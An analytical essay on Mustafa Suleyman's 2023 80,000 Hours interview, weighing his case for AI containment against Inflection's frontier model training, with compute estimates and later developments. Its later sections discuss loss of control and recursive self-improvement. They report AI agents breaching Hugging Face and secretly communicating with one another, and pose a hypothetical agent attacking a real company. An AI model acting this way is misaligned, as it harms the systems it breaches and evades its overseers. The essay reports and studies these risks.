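# Rob Wiblin and Mustafa Suleyman on containing AI while building frontier models (80,000 Hours, 2023)

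## The book, the company and the interview

Mustafa Suleyman is a British entrepreneur who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010. In September 2023 he was running a newer AI company, Inflection, and promoting a book about the dangers of AI. The 80,000 Hours Podcast published an hour-long interview with him on 1 September. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, was head of research at 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers tackling what it regards as the world's most pressing problems, including risks from AI. Listeners who sent in questions repeatedly asked how Suleyman could call on society to contain AI and slow it down while his own company trained larger and larger models.

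Suleyman dropped out of Oxford to help start a telephone helpline for young Muslims, and then worked on human rights policy with the Mayor of London. He founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis, a childhood friend, and Shane Legg. Google bought the company in 2014. Suleyman headed its applied work, moved to a policy job at Google in 2019, and left in 2022 to start Inflection. Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) lists his co-founders there as Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, and Karén Simonyan.

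80,000 Hours had only an hour with Suleyman, who was on a book tour, and Wiblin said at the end that he had been talking fast to fit in extra questions. The organisation posted a summary, *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader wondered why Wiblin had not followed up on one of Suleyman's answers. A reply, evidently from Wiblin, said there had not been enough time and that listeners could judge the answer for themselves. Wiblin therefore did not necessarily agree with the answers he left unchallenged.

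### The argument of the book

Suleyman and Bhaskar begin *The Coming Wave* (2023) by observing that almost every important technology in history has become cheaper and easier to use, and has then spread widely. They expect the same of two technologies now arriving together, AI and synthetic biology, which is the design and engineering of organisms. Suleyman recalls a seminar, shortly before the Covid pandemic, at which a professor described DNA synthesisers, machines that print strands of DNA to order. They cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and fit on a bench in a garage. The professor concluded that one person probably already had the capacity to kill a billion people.

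Suleyman and Bhaskar worry most about proliferation, the spread of such capabilities to many people and groups, including hostile ones. In AI, capabilities can spread quickly through open weights, where a developer publishes the parameters a model has learned and anyone can then run and modify the model. (Wiblin and Suleyman called this "open sourcing".) The book gives several reasons why the spread is hard to stop. The new technologies have uses in nearly every field, improve very fast, let small groups have disproportionately large effects, and increasingly operate without human direction. Governments want them for geopolitical advantage and companies for profit, while researchers publish openly by custom.

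In their glossary, the authors use "containment" to mean the power to monitor, restrict and control technologies, and perhaps even to shut them down. The containment problem is the tendency of technology to spread widely and to have effects that nobody can predict or control. The first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", and a later one is titled "Containment Must Be Possible". By 2026 Suleyman was using "containment" more narrowly, to mean enforced limits on what an AI system can do.

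The case for "must" rests on two bad outcomes. If everyone gets the new tools, someone may eventually use them for an engineered pandemic or a devastating cyberattack. Suleyman and Bhaskar grant that each such event may be unlikely, but think even a slim chance demands urgent attention. If frightened governments clamp down instead, they will need dystopian levels of surveillance. Suleyman and Bhaskar don't think a moratorium is a way out either, because states and companies are unlikely to give up such power unilaterally and technologically stagnant societies tend to collapse. Their alternative is the "narrow path", a balance between openness and closure that avoids both outcomes but gets harder to maintain as the technology becomes cheaper and more powerful.

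If containment comes in degrees, the two chapter titles contradict each other less than they seem to. Governments already monitor many technologies but have almost never shut one down worldwide. Worley's review of *The Coming Wave* for the US Air Force's university picks out a typical piece of the book's evidence for failure, the Ottoman Empire's attempt to hold back the printing press. That evidence concerns the strong end of the definition, while most of the book's recommendations are nearer the weak end.

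### Ten steps

The recommendations come in ten steps, which start with engineers and widen to the public. The first is technical safety research on the scale of the Apollo programme. The second is audits, since safety measures are of little use if nobody can verify that they work. In the interview, Suleyman put audits of scale first among the pledges he wanted to become law. These would require companies to declare the size of their latest model. He also favoured tests of what models can do, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

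Suleyman had found it difficult to decide who should have access to a laboratory's models, because academic researchers might well take what they learned to a competitor a couple of years later. He leaned towards commercial security-testing firms, which depend on keeping clients' secrets but can still state publicly whether a company meets a standard. He had discussed the idea with Jen Easterly, then head of the US cybersecurity agency. He did not address the incentive such a firm has to be lenient towards a laboratory that pays it.

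Choke points, the third step, are places in the supply chain where a few firms hold most of the capacity. Nvidia dominates the design of advanced AI chips, TSMC their manufacture and ASML the machines that make them, and a handful of companies run most of the world's cloud computing. A government that restricts sales at one of these points slows everyone downstream. Suleyman and Bhaskar claim only that this delays development in some areas for a while, giving regulation and defences time to catch up.

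Suleyman's view of the American export controls on chips suggests that the gain can be modest. He told Wiblin that the weaker chip still on sale to China probably slowed Chinese developers by 30% to 50%, and that they could make up the difference by buying more chips. He expected losing access to the next generation of chips to hurt them far more.

The fourth step bears directly on Suleyman's own position. "Credible critics must become practitioners", he writes. He argues that people who worry about AI should help build it, because those who only write op-eds and theoretical frameworks overrate their influence. In *AI's Wave* (2024), a review of the book, Mitcham and Fuchs observe that he presents himself as the model.

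Of the remaining steps, the fifth is for companies to tie profit to a social purpose. The sixth is for governments to build technology themselves so that they understand what they regulate, and the seventh is to make international agreements comparable to the nuclear treaties. The eighth is a culture in which laboratories admit failures, and the ninth is a popular movement that demands controls. Suleyman concedes that the "we" who are supposed to fix technology's problems do not yet exist as a body capable of acting. The tenth step is coherence among the other nine. The 80,000 Hours summary of the episode describes this step rather differently, as a warning not to rely on delay for too long and to look for a new, fairly stable arrangement.

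### Inflection in 2023

Inflection was where Suleyman followed his own fourth step. It had about 40 staff and had raised more than $1 billion. Its product was Pi, short for "personal intelligence", a chatbot for conversation and emotional support. Wiblin described the hope for it as a mix of therapist, supportive friend, business consultant and executive assistant. Suleyman said that Inflection had deliberately kept Pi from being general: it did not write code, and other companies could not build their own products on the model. (A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the claim about code trivial to disprove.)

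The company's work was still relevant to the dangers in the book, because it was also building one of the largest supercomputers in the world to train models bigger than OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 was then the leading frontier model (a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time). Size here usually means training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The public version of Pi ran on one of Inflection's smaller models, so the company's place at the frontier depended on the chips it was installing and what it planned to do with them.

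### Oversight that did not last

Suleyman had earlier tried to put the laboratories under outside scrutiny, and he said this took up a huge part of his ten years at DeepMind. When Google bought the company, the founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale. DeepMind declined to say who sat on it.

The founders then tried to turn DeepMind into what Suleyman called a "global interest company". It would have been a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form without shareholders. Its directors would have had a legal duty to consider everyone with a stake in their decisions. Its charter included an ethics and safety mission for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outdoes people at every cognitive skill. It could also have spent much of its income on scientific and social aims.

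Google's external council was the shortest-lived of the three. Walker (2019) announced it in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* on 26 March 2019, with eight members and four meetings planned for that year. Two members drew immediate objections, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's AI council faces blowback over a conservative member*. Dyan Gibbens ran a company developing autonomous systems for the defence industry. Kay Coles James, who provoked more anger, was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* reports that one member quit within days and thousands of Google employees called for James's removal over past remarks about transgender people and immigrants. Google ended the council on 4 April.

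Suleyman remembered it somewhat differently, with nine members, three of whom resigned before James herself stepped down. He blamed a campaign on Twitter and university campuses at the height of "cancel culture". According to reports from the time, Google's own staff played a larger part, and Google made the decision to dissolve the council. I think that decision is the more important point, because it shows that the council had no power to block anything and that the company that had set it up could end it in nine days.

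Suleyman said Alphabet, Google's parent company, then backed away from the global interest company too, because it feared the same trouble. That may be only part of the explanation. People familiar with the talks have since said that Alphabet executives were resisting a separate DeepMind as early as 2015, because they thought AI was too strategic to let go. According to Analytics India Magazine, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, the founders argued that no single corporation should control such powerful technology, and Google turned them down. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group. The unit's new head reports directly to Google's chief executive, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

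When Wiblin asked what a laboratory could realistically do next to bring in wider society, Suleyman said he was stuck. He had earlier said of outside oversight, "Naturally, power doesn't want that". He now looked to governments, which he said should deal with most of the threats in his book, while Inflection's part was to make a safe product and argue for regulation. He had found national security officials more sober than Silicon Valley, provided he talked to them about misuse and left out superintelligence. Relying on governments is a problem because, according to the book, the same wave of technology will weaken the nation-state just when everyone needs it most.

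### The book's critics

Some people in the technology industry thought Suleyman was too gloomy and called him a "decel", short for decelerationist, a word he had to look up. He told Wiblin that the label was "bananas", given what he was doing with his company. He said he was neither an optimist nor a pessimist, and that anyone who thought he had the facts wrong should challenge them.

In the book, Suleyman calls the reaction he kept meeting "pessimism aversion", the tendency of people, especially elites, to ignore or play down accounts they find too negative. He once warned a dozen technology leaders about job losses and AI weapons, ending with a picture of the torch-bearing mob from *The Simpsons*, and they stared at him blankly. He admits that he has the same habit, and that after the seminar on DNA synthesisers he kept quiet and went out to dinner with everyone else.

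Pessimism aversion may well explain why some listeners dismissed the warning, but it doesn't show that the warning is right, and anyone can make the same charge in return. Mitcham and Fuchs do so when they ask whether any nation or international body could really detect and prevent dangerous AI development, and whether Suleyman is now the one looking away. They find many of his proposals "deeply naive and unrealistic". They think Apollo is the wrong comparison because landing on the moon was a hard but well-defined problem, while an international AI safety programme would not be well defined. They acknowledge that lawmakers in Europe and the United States had begun to act on the steps concerning government and treaties.

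Shapiro (2023), in the Guardian's *The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman review*, asks who would carry out Suleyman's proposals. Suleyman wants companies to spend 20% of their research budgets on safety but gives no reason why they would, and he proposes a treaty against proliferation without explaining how anyone would enforce it. Shapiro, a professor of law and philosophy at Yale, also thought that AI might stall, as it had before, giving society time to adapt. AI has not stalled in the three years since, so the objection about enforcement is the stronger of the two.

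Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), reviewing *The Coming Wave* in a US military journal, accept the containment problem but dispute the book's reliance on the nation-state. They argue that rivalry between states helps drive the race, so containment would have to be international and states would have to give up some sovereignty. Since Suleyman already calls for treaties in his seventh step, the disagreement is largely about how much.

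A reviewer of *The Coming Wave* on the forum LessWrong had a more basic difficulty and could only guess what Suleyman means by containment. That is a little harsh, as the glossary defines the word, but the definition lists powers without settling which of them society needs over which technologies. The reviewer notes that the book has only one sentence on avoiding autonomy and recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving themselves or their successors), and cannot tell whether Suleyman ranks those rules above a ban on AI in electioneering. The reviewer also doubts the advice that critics should help to build AI, arguing that it depends on controversial assumptions that Suleyman never adequately explains.

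## Does building frontier models undermine containment?

Late in the interview, Wiblin asked Suleyman whether his own actions were helping to speed up the race towards dangerous capabilities. In his book, Suleyman recommends audits and choke points as ways to slow development down and gain time to find solutions. But Inflection might train a language model with 10 or 100 times the compute of GPT-4 over the following 18 months.

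Suleyman didn't think that building frontier models undermines containment. He said the main threat came from the proliferation of power rather than from the models themselves, and that a training run at frontier scale was not dangerous in itself. He also gave two reasons for building the models that would apply even if they were dangerous: other developers would build them whatever Inflection did, and a company that builds them gets a say in how society handles them.

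### Would holding back have changed anything?

Suleyman pointed to geopolitical rivalry and to researchers' strong desire to work on these models in the open. He said that with incentives like these, the whole system "defaults to production", and the models would be no less likely to be built if he stayed out. Wiblin inferred that Inflection's competitors race because they expect to profit and would not change course if Inflection gave up its big training run, and Suleyman agreed completely.

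However, Wiblin had asked about speed, and Suleyman's reply only addressed whether the models would be built. Even if someone was bound to build them eventually, another well-funded competitor could bring them forward by some months. Suleyman treats months as valuable in his own book, where delay is all he expects from choke points. He also told Wiblin that he would step back from autonomy and recursive self-improvement when the time came. If one company's restraint achieves nothing now, it is unclear what it would achieve then, beyond keeping that company free of blame.

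Wiblin later asked about Anthropic. He had read in Vox that it would train or release a powerful model once another laboratory had done so, but was reluctant to go first in case that intensified the race. Suleyman disagreed and said Anthropic was trying to be first to train at scale, though he added that he respected the company and that Wiblin should ask its staff. He was just as sceptical of a recent statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that OpenAI was not training GPT-5. Anthropic's supposed policy makes sense only if laboratories react to one another. Suleyman had just agreed that Inflection's rivals would not react to Inflection, but he was evidently watching them closely himself.

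Every leading laboratory can make the same argument, and each may be right about itself even though together they create the race. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the race consisted of four or five companies, and that a chief executive who really wanted to minimise the risk would at least try to get them to slow down together before calling the situation hopeless. Geoffrey Irving, who did safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, made a similar point on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026. He said that fewer than ten people could slow AI down if they agreed to, namely the heads of the laboratories, the leaders of a couple of countries and possibly some people in China. He added that none of the laboratory heads wanted to hear this, and that they would consider only steps that others took too.

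Having few competitors doesn't guarantee agreement. Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, recalls the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic weapons under international control. It failed within a year because neither of the two sides would leave the race first. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, still rejects the companies' claim that they have no choice. So the commenter's objection doesn't show that coordination would have worked in 2023, but it does show that Suleyman needed to explain why it would fail. He had explained only why acting alone would fail.

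### How large a model could Inflection train?

Suleyman wanted laboratories to be open about scale. Inflection disclosed how many chips it had, he said, so that anyone could work out roughly how large its models would be, and he thought Google DeepMind should declare the compute behind its Gemini model. Inflection had 6,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips training models and expected to have 22,000 by December 2023. (He also said it was adding 1,000 to 2,000 a month, which would not have been enough to get there.)

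An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second (989 teraFLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. For 22,000 chips this comes to about 22 exaFLOP/s, or 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, which matches Inflection's own figure in insideHPC's *22,000 GPUs* (2023). Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data and for each other, so a realistic estimate might be 40% of the peak:

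22,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 8.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the development of AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4. A cluster running at about 8.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would take 28 days to do that much computation, and proportionally longer for larger runs. Its chips are about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which would roughly halve these times.

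| Training compute | Time in 16-bit | Time in 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Same as GPT-4 | 28 days | 14 days |
| 10 times GPT-4 | 9 months | 4½ months |
| 100 times GPT-4 | 7.6 years | 3.8 years |

Training a single model on the whole cluster for 18 months would have used about 20 times GPT-4's compute, or 40 times in 8-bit. The lower end of the plan was therefore feasible, but the upper end would have required Inflection to buy many more chips. There may have been some confusion about the baseline. The written summary of the episode compared the planned run with ChatGPT, which originally ran on GPT-3.5. Suleyman put GPT-4 at five times the compute of GPT-3.5, so 100 times GPT-3.5 would be 20 times GPT-4, which the cluster could just about have managed. But in the interview he clearly said 100 times larger than "the current frontier models".

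Suleyman told Wiblin that Inflection was training models bigger than GPT-4, but it announced none before he left. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023), published that November, reports that the model was trained on 5,000 H100s with about 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly half of GPT-4's compute. In it, the company invites recruits to join "as we scale 100x from here". Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (2024), published in March, reports that the next model reached more than 94% of GPT-4's average performance with 40% of the training compute.

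This makes the charge less serious in practice than it looked in 2023. A company that gets close to GPT-4 a year after its release isn't setting the pace, although it still competes for chips, money and researchers, which may push others to spend more. But the charge of inconsistency is about what Suleyman intended, and he intended to go far beyond GPT-4. He deserves credit for openness, because Inflection published its compute for Inflection-2, while Epoch AI had to estimate the figure for the first large Gemini model from test scores and what was known of the hardware.

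Suleyman also forecast that the industry would be training models 1,000 times larger within three years, or by about September 2026, which looks a year or more too early. If GPT-4 is the baseline, such a model would take 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train. The first model that Epoch AI estimates at more than 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025 and which used about 22 times GPT-4's compute. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected the largest site's capacity to more than double by the end of 2026. At a little over 40 GPT-4-sized runs a month, that site would need about two years for a run 1,000 times GPT-4's size. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 a month by the end of 2027, which would cut the time to under five months.

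### The move to Microsoft

On 19 March 2024, twelve days after Inflection announced its last model under Suleyman, Microsoft hired him to run a new consumer AI division. Karén Simonyan went with him as chief scientist. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* (2024) that "several members" of the Inflection team were joining too. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated and found that Microsoft had taken almost the whole team.

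The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes the rest of the deal. Microsoft bought a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, paid for a promise that Inflection and its shareholders would not sue over the hiring, and increased a line of credit. Microsoft did not need Pi because it already had a chatbot, Copilot. Maginative's *Inflection AI Pivots as CEO Mustafa Suleyman Joins Microsoft* reports that what remained of Inflection turned to custom models for businesses. Inflection had begun this work before the deal, although Suleyman had told Wiblin only months earlier that it did not let others build on its model.

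Inflection's withdrawal might seem to test whether one company's absence matters, and some of the CMA's findings support Suleyman. Competitors did not regard Inflection as a material constraint, and they could easily have copied many of the features it was developing. Pi had struggled to gain or keep users. If Inflection had never existed, the other chatbot companies would probably have done much the same.

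But the CMA was asking about competition between products, which is only part of the race. It also found that the team could carry on with its plans inside Microsoft, so these engineers never stopped building AI and moved to a company with far more money. Nobody can tell from the deal what would have happened if Suleyman, his staff and the $1.5 billion they raised had stayed out of the race from the start. A public refusal by a co-founder of DeepMind might have influenced politicians or other researchers, or it might have been quickly forgotten.

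The CMA's findings also make it harder for Suleyman to argue that Inflection could steer the AI race by taking part in it. If the company was too small to affect the race by leaving, he has to explain how it could have enough influence to steer it.

### A seat at the table

Suleyman's explanation was that governments consult the companies that build frontier models. In July 2023 Inflection was one of seven companies that signed eight voluntary safety commitments at the White House. He said that being there let him push ethics and safety to the front of the discussion and widen the range of policies that people took seriously. This is consistent with Inflection being commercially unimportant, since a company with few customers can still influence the wording of a rule.

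Suleyman also gave a technical reason for his book's advice that critics should help to build AI. He said that people without access to the newest models and the resources to experiment on them will always be a couple of years behind. He believed that safety-minded staff at OpenAI and DeepMind took the same view. He offered Pi as proof that careful design could work. But Inflection had not published anything about its alignment methods, so other laboratories could not learn much from the example.

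Even some who want safety researchers to leave accept part of this. In October 2026, Bengio urged them to go, arguing that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the aim of releasing the next model. But he conceded that insiders have access to far more information and resources than the public. Irving thinks many should move to governments or non-profits because the laboratories already have plenty of safety researchers, so one more adds less there than elsewhere. But he thought it would probably be bad if all of them left at once.

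Both men were addressing employees. Suleyman's case was harder to defend, because a founder creates a new competitor, while a safety researcher who joins an existing laboratory adds safety work. Irving's career also suggests another way to gain influence, since the UK institute did not have to compete to build the largest models for governments to listen to it. He told Reed that the institute had brought him closer to national security and policy than he had been at a laboratory, and that some governments listen only to other governments.

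Influence is worth having only if it changes what companies do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses outside red teams. They scored all 16 companies that had signed by 2024, using only what each company had itself disclosed by the end of that year. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

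The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Inflection got 37%, the lowest of the original seven by 30 points. Inflection and ten other companies scored nothing for protecting their model weights. Four of Inflection's eleven points came from the commitment on watermarking, which many companies met by default because they made no audio or images. But only Inflection and Google got the point for giving their trust and safety teams real authority.

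Holding this score against Suleyman would be unfair, because he had left with most of the staff nine months before the cut-off. A zero can also mean that a company did something but didn't publish it. The study is more useful for judging the commitments themselves. The version that Inflection signed applied only to models more powerful than the existing frontier, which included GPT-4. By Inflection's own test results, neither of the models it announced afterwards was more powerful than that frontier. A later version, for companies that signed in September 2023, covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

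Wang and colleagues found that nobody had set up a way to monitor compliance, and they could not tell whether companies had changed their behaviour or had already been doing what they promised. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier safety that Inflection never joined. Suleyman took part, but there is no sign yet that his involvement changed what any company did, so the claim of influence remains largely unproven.

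### From pledges to law

Suleyman did not think voluntary pledges were enough. When Wiblin asked which should become compulsory in the US and UK, he named three. The first was audits of scale. The second was a framework to stop models from coaching non-specialists in making bombs or biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The third was to keep models out of electioneering altogether, so that Pi would not even explain the difference between two candidates. He accepted that this would deprive voters of some useful information and that people could get around it with open models, but he wanted to make such uses a little harder and more taboo.

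He presented these as voluntary commitments that should become law, but only the second clearly matches one of the eight. The 30 indicators use the commitments' wording, and none covers model size or elections. On weapons, the companies promised to test their models, and Wang and colleagues found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had covered all the listed risks.

The European Union has come closest to fulfilling the first duty. Its AI Act sets a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, almost exactly the amount used to train Inflection-2. In the United States, President Biden's executive order on AI imposed some mandatory requirements, but the government later rescinded it and left the voluntary commitments in place. In October 2026 Bengio did not expect sufficient regulation to arrive in time, even though the companies were asking for it.

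The size of a training run has also become a poorer guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, though probably more for GPT-5's development overall, including experiments. Auditors who recorded only the final run would have ranked GPT-5 as a smaller concern than GPT-4.5.

### The call for coordination in 2026

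By September 2026 Suleyman was asking laboratories to disclose their models' capabilities instead. A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had outlined a plan to slow AI development. Suleyman told Sebastian Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that it was time for the laboratories to coordinate, by which he meant "disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". He would not say whether Microsoft was part of a safety pact that Altman had hinted at.

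He also said he and other lab heads had been discussing safety and the pace of development for years. That partly answers the commenter who thought he should have tried, although the talks evidently did not lead to a slowdown. Amodei had offered to give independent evaluators permanent access inside Anthropic. Suleyman said labs had been suggesting this for years too, and listed the obstacles: finding a neutral third party, deciding what the evaluators would do, setting a date and working out the details with regulators. He had run into the first problem in 2023, when he couldn't decide which outsiders to trust with a lab's models.

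Disclosure would show outsiders how fast companies were developing AI, but it wouldn't slow them down. A joint slowdown also has a legal problem, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. AI executives have said they would need the government's consent, as Herrera reports, and President Trump had just called the doomsday scenarios exaggerated. A company could slow down on its own without anyone's consent, but Suleyman had ruled that out in 2023 because he thought it would make no difference.

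## Is a larger model dangerous before it can act on its own?

Suleyman's other reason for carrying on in 2023 was that he didn't think Inflection's models were dangerous to train. He distinguished between misuse, where people with bad intentions use a model to do serious harm, and a model escaping human control. He treated misuse as a problem for the next few years. He thought loss of control was about a decade away, and he saw no evidence yet that developers would have to slow down to avoid it.

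Suleyman's ten years was a rough estimate. He told 80,000 Hours that he could only think in blocks of time that were short, medium or very far out, and ten years was his medium block. He said people in the field were "really bad" at these estimates, and recalled a 2011 conference in Oxford where participants wrote down when they expected AGI and their answers varied enormously. He still didn't find ten years reassuring, because it meant giving "a nontrivial percentage to some kind of existential threat" within a decade.

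### Two capabilities to watch

Suleyman named two capabilities that could make AI dangerous sooner. The first was autonomy, where developers design a model to set its own goals, learn to use any tool and make decisions without human oversight. The second was recursive self-improvement, where a model updates its own code and retrains itself on new data. Inflection was working on neither. "We're not an AGI company", he said, "we're not trying to build a superintelligence."

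Wiblin asked Suleyman to confirm that a model trained with 100 times GPT-4's compute would be far more capable, but not yet dangerous if it was still only a chatbot, because it couldn't act in the world. Suleyman agreed, and he expected larger models to be easier to control. He said developers had found that they could shape the behaviour of larger models more precisely, although critics of GPT-3 had predicted that language models would always be racist and toxic. He also said that Pi resisted every known jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its rules).

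That evidence was about what a chatbot writes, and is of little use for predicting how the same model would behave with a goal, tools and several days to work. Size and autonomy are also harder to separate than Suleyman suggested. A developer can turn a chatbot's underlying model into an agent by connecting it to tools and letting it work through a task step by step, and a more capable model generally makes a more capable agent.

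Wiblin pointed out that many people were already trying to do this, and asked what would stop them from producing useful agents for another ten years. Suleyman first said he didn't expect useful examples. He then said that developers might well be working on these capabilities, but that the results would be the start of a path towards a greater threat, not necessarily an existential threat themselves. He didn't name anything that would hold developers back. He had argued that commercial and geopolitical pressure made larger models inevitable, and the same pressure would presumably make agents inevitable too, since they are worth more to customers.

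Inflection's restraint also bound only Inflection, and nearly all its staff were at Microsoft within seven months.

Suleyman promised to step back from autonomy and self-improvement when that became necessary, but he didn't say how he would know when it was. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that nobody knows when self-improvement will begin. Suleyman had partly conceded this by admitting how bad the field's forecasts were. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for self-improvement than for most technologies, because each round could speed up the next and leave little time between the first clear sign and the point where stopping is hard. A company could deal with part of the problem by setting a limit in advance, such as a score on a test of AI research at which it would halt training, but Suleyman didn't offer one in the interview.

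### The Modern Turing Test

Suleyman had said that an AI might plausibly pass his proposed Modern Turing Test within two years, yet he saw no need to slow down for about ten years. Listeners had noticed that these views seemed to conflict. A machine passes Alan Turing's original test if it can be mistaken for a person in written conversation. To pass Suleyman's test, an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million by running an online business. Wiblin thought running such a business would require a wide range of skills and, judging by the profit, superhuman performance.

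Suleyman replied that he had always included the qualification "with minor human oversight". The AI might invent a product, arrange for a factory to make it, negotiate the price and find a company to ship it. A person would register the business and manage the bank account.

This doesn't resolve much of the tension. A person who controls the bank account can refuse a payment, which is a real check, but registering a company is only paperwork. The AI would still be using tools, making decisions and negotiating with people over weeks or months, which is close to the first capability he said should give developers pause. If he thought this plausible by 2025, he had reason to expect that caution would be needed at about the same time.

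The two-year forecast was too early. In spring 2025 Anthropic and a testing company, Andon Labs, let a version of Anthropic's model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked Claude into discounts. Newer models did better when the companies continued the experiment later that year, but came nowhere near a tenfold return.

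But the test is a poor measure of danger. Hardly any human entrepreneur could turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months, so an AI could do serious damage long before it passed. An agent might also be bad at retail but very good at breaking into computers.

### Talking about misalignment

Suleyman had tactical reasons for focusing on misuse. He said that the "obsession with superintelligence" had been a huge distraction, because people in policy circles decided that the subject was speculative and not for them. Many people who had barely heard of AGI knew the paperclip thought experiment, in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into them. He wanted people to stop talking about it. Even in 2020, he thought, such ideas were premature and put off potential allies.

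Wiblin suggested that the past year's progress had made superintelligence a more acceptable subject. Suleyman agreed, and was relieved that people could now try a chatbot and imagine something 10 or 100 times better.

The tactic has a drawback, because officials who hear mainly about misuse are likely to focus their rules on it. The three rules Suleyman most wanted to make compulsory covered model size, help with weapons and electioneering. None would have directly restricted autonomy or self-improvement.

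Wiblin's last question was whether misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims nobody intended, was urgent even if the danger was ten years off. He said that ten years isn't long and that the problem might be very hard. Suleyman apologised for seeming to trivialise it and said he had been talking about tactics. He called misalignment "a super critical issue" and said that ten times more people should be working on it.

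Suleyman had argued about more than tactics, though. Earlier he had rejected the idea that a model might get out of its box, deceive people and change its own goals simply because someone had trained it. He called this anthropomorphism, and even in his closing concession he was wary of the word "deception". The two positions are compatible, because someone can believe that today's models are safe and still want researchers to start early. But if the field had only a tenth of the people it needed, the case for training much larger models as fast as possible was weaker than he made it sound.

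Suleyman has remained wary of starker language about AI risk. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at more than 10%, and Suleyman told Herrera that this was "not really a helpful frame". Suleyman's own estimate in 2023, a "nontrivial percentage", was vaguer but not obviously lower.

### Agents in 2026

By then, AI agents had proved useful. They often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Suleyman told Herrera that models that had struggled to write a coherent sentence a few years earlier could now write flawless code and breach systems. He was referring to an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Herrera describes a series of incidents, including some in which agents secretly communicated with one another.

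These incidents are consistent with Suleyman's claim that a chatbot is harmless until it can act. Agents can break into systems because they have tools and can choose their own steps, which is roughly the autonomy he had warned about. The incidents were not the runaway intelligence explosion that he had said was a decade away.

But it came within about three years, and an agent can do harm that doesn't fit either of his categories. Suppose that testers ask an agent to break into a simulated network, but a configuration error gives the agent access to the internet and it attacks a real company instead. The agent would be doing the job it was given, but on the wrong target, with nobody misusing it and no grand plan of its own. A company that watches only for criminals and runaway superintelligence could easily miss this kind of failure.

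The second warning capability has also begun to appear, in a weaker form than Suleyman described. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. People still run these laboratories and decide what to train, so this isn't yet a model retraining itself without human direction. But the forum commenter's objection is now more pressing, because tasks are passing from people to AI gradually, and there may never be an obvious day on which a company should keep a promise to step back.

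### A superintelligence with limits

In November 2025 Suleyman announced that Microsoft AI had formed a superintelligence team under his leadership. He explained the decision in an essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), and defined superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks. The humanist version would be extremely capable but "subordinate" and "controllable". Its autonomy would be subject to real restrictions, and it would tend towards specific fields such as medicine or energy.

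Suleyman has a reasonable case that his principles hadn't changed, despite the plain contrast with "we're not trying to build a superintelligence". In 2023 he was describing Inflection's plans, not promising never to work on superintelligence. He had objected to autonomy and self-improvement, not to capability as such. In the essay he again worried about "autonomous, constantly evolving and improving systems", whose behaviour nobody could predict. A system that can outperform every doctor at diagnosis but can't set its own goals or rewrite itself is consistent with what he told Wiblin.

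His main example was MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that he said had solved 85% of a set of difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors solved about 20% at best, although Microsoft had them work without colleagues or reference books. Suleyman thought that a series of specialised systems like this one would be easier to align and contain than one general superintelligence.

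However, MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, a program that directs general-purpose language models through the steps of a diagnosis. The specialisation comes from how Microsoft uses the models, which can do many other things. Some of Suleyman's plans were also broad, such as giving everyone an AI companion that would help them learn, act and be productive. He was clear about restricting autonomy but didn't say outright that humanist superintelligence would never improve itself.

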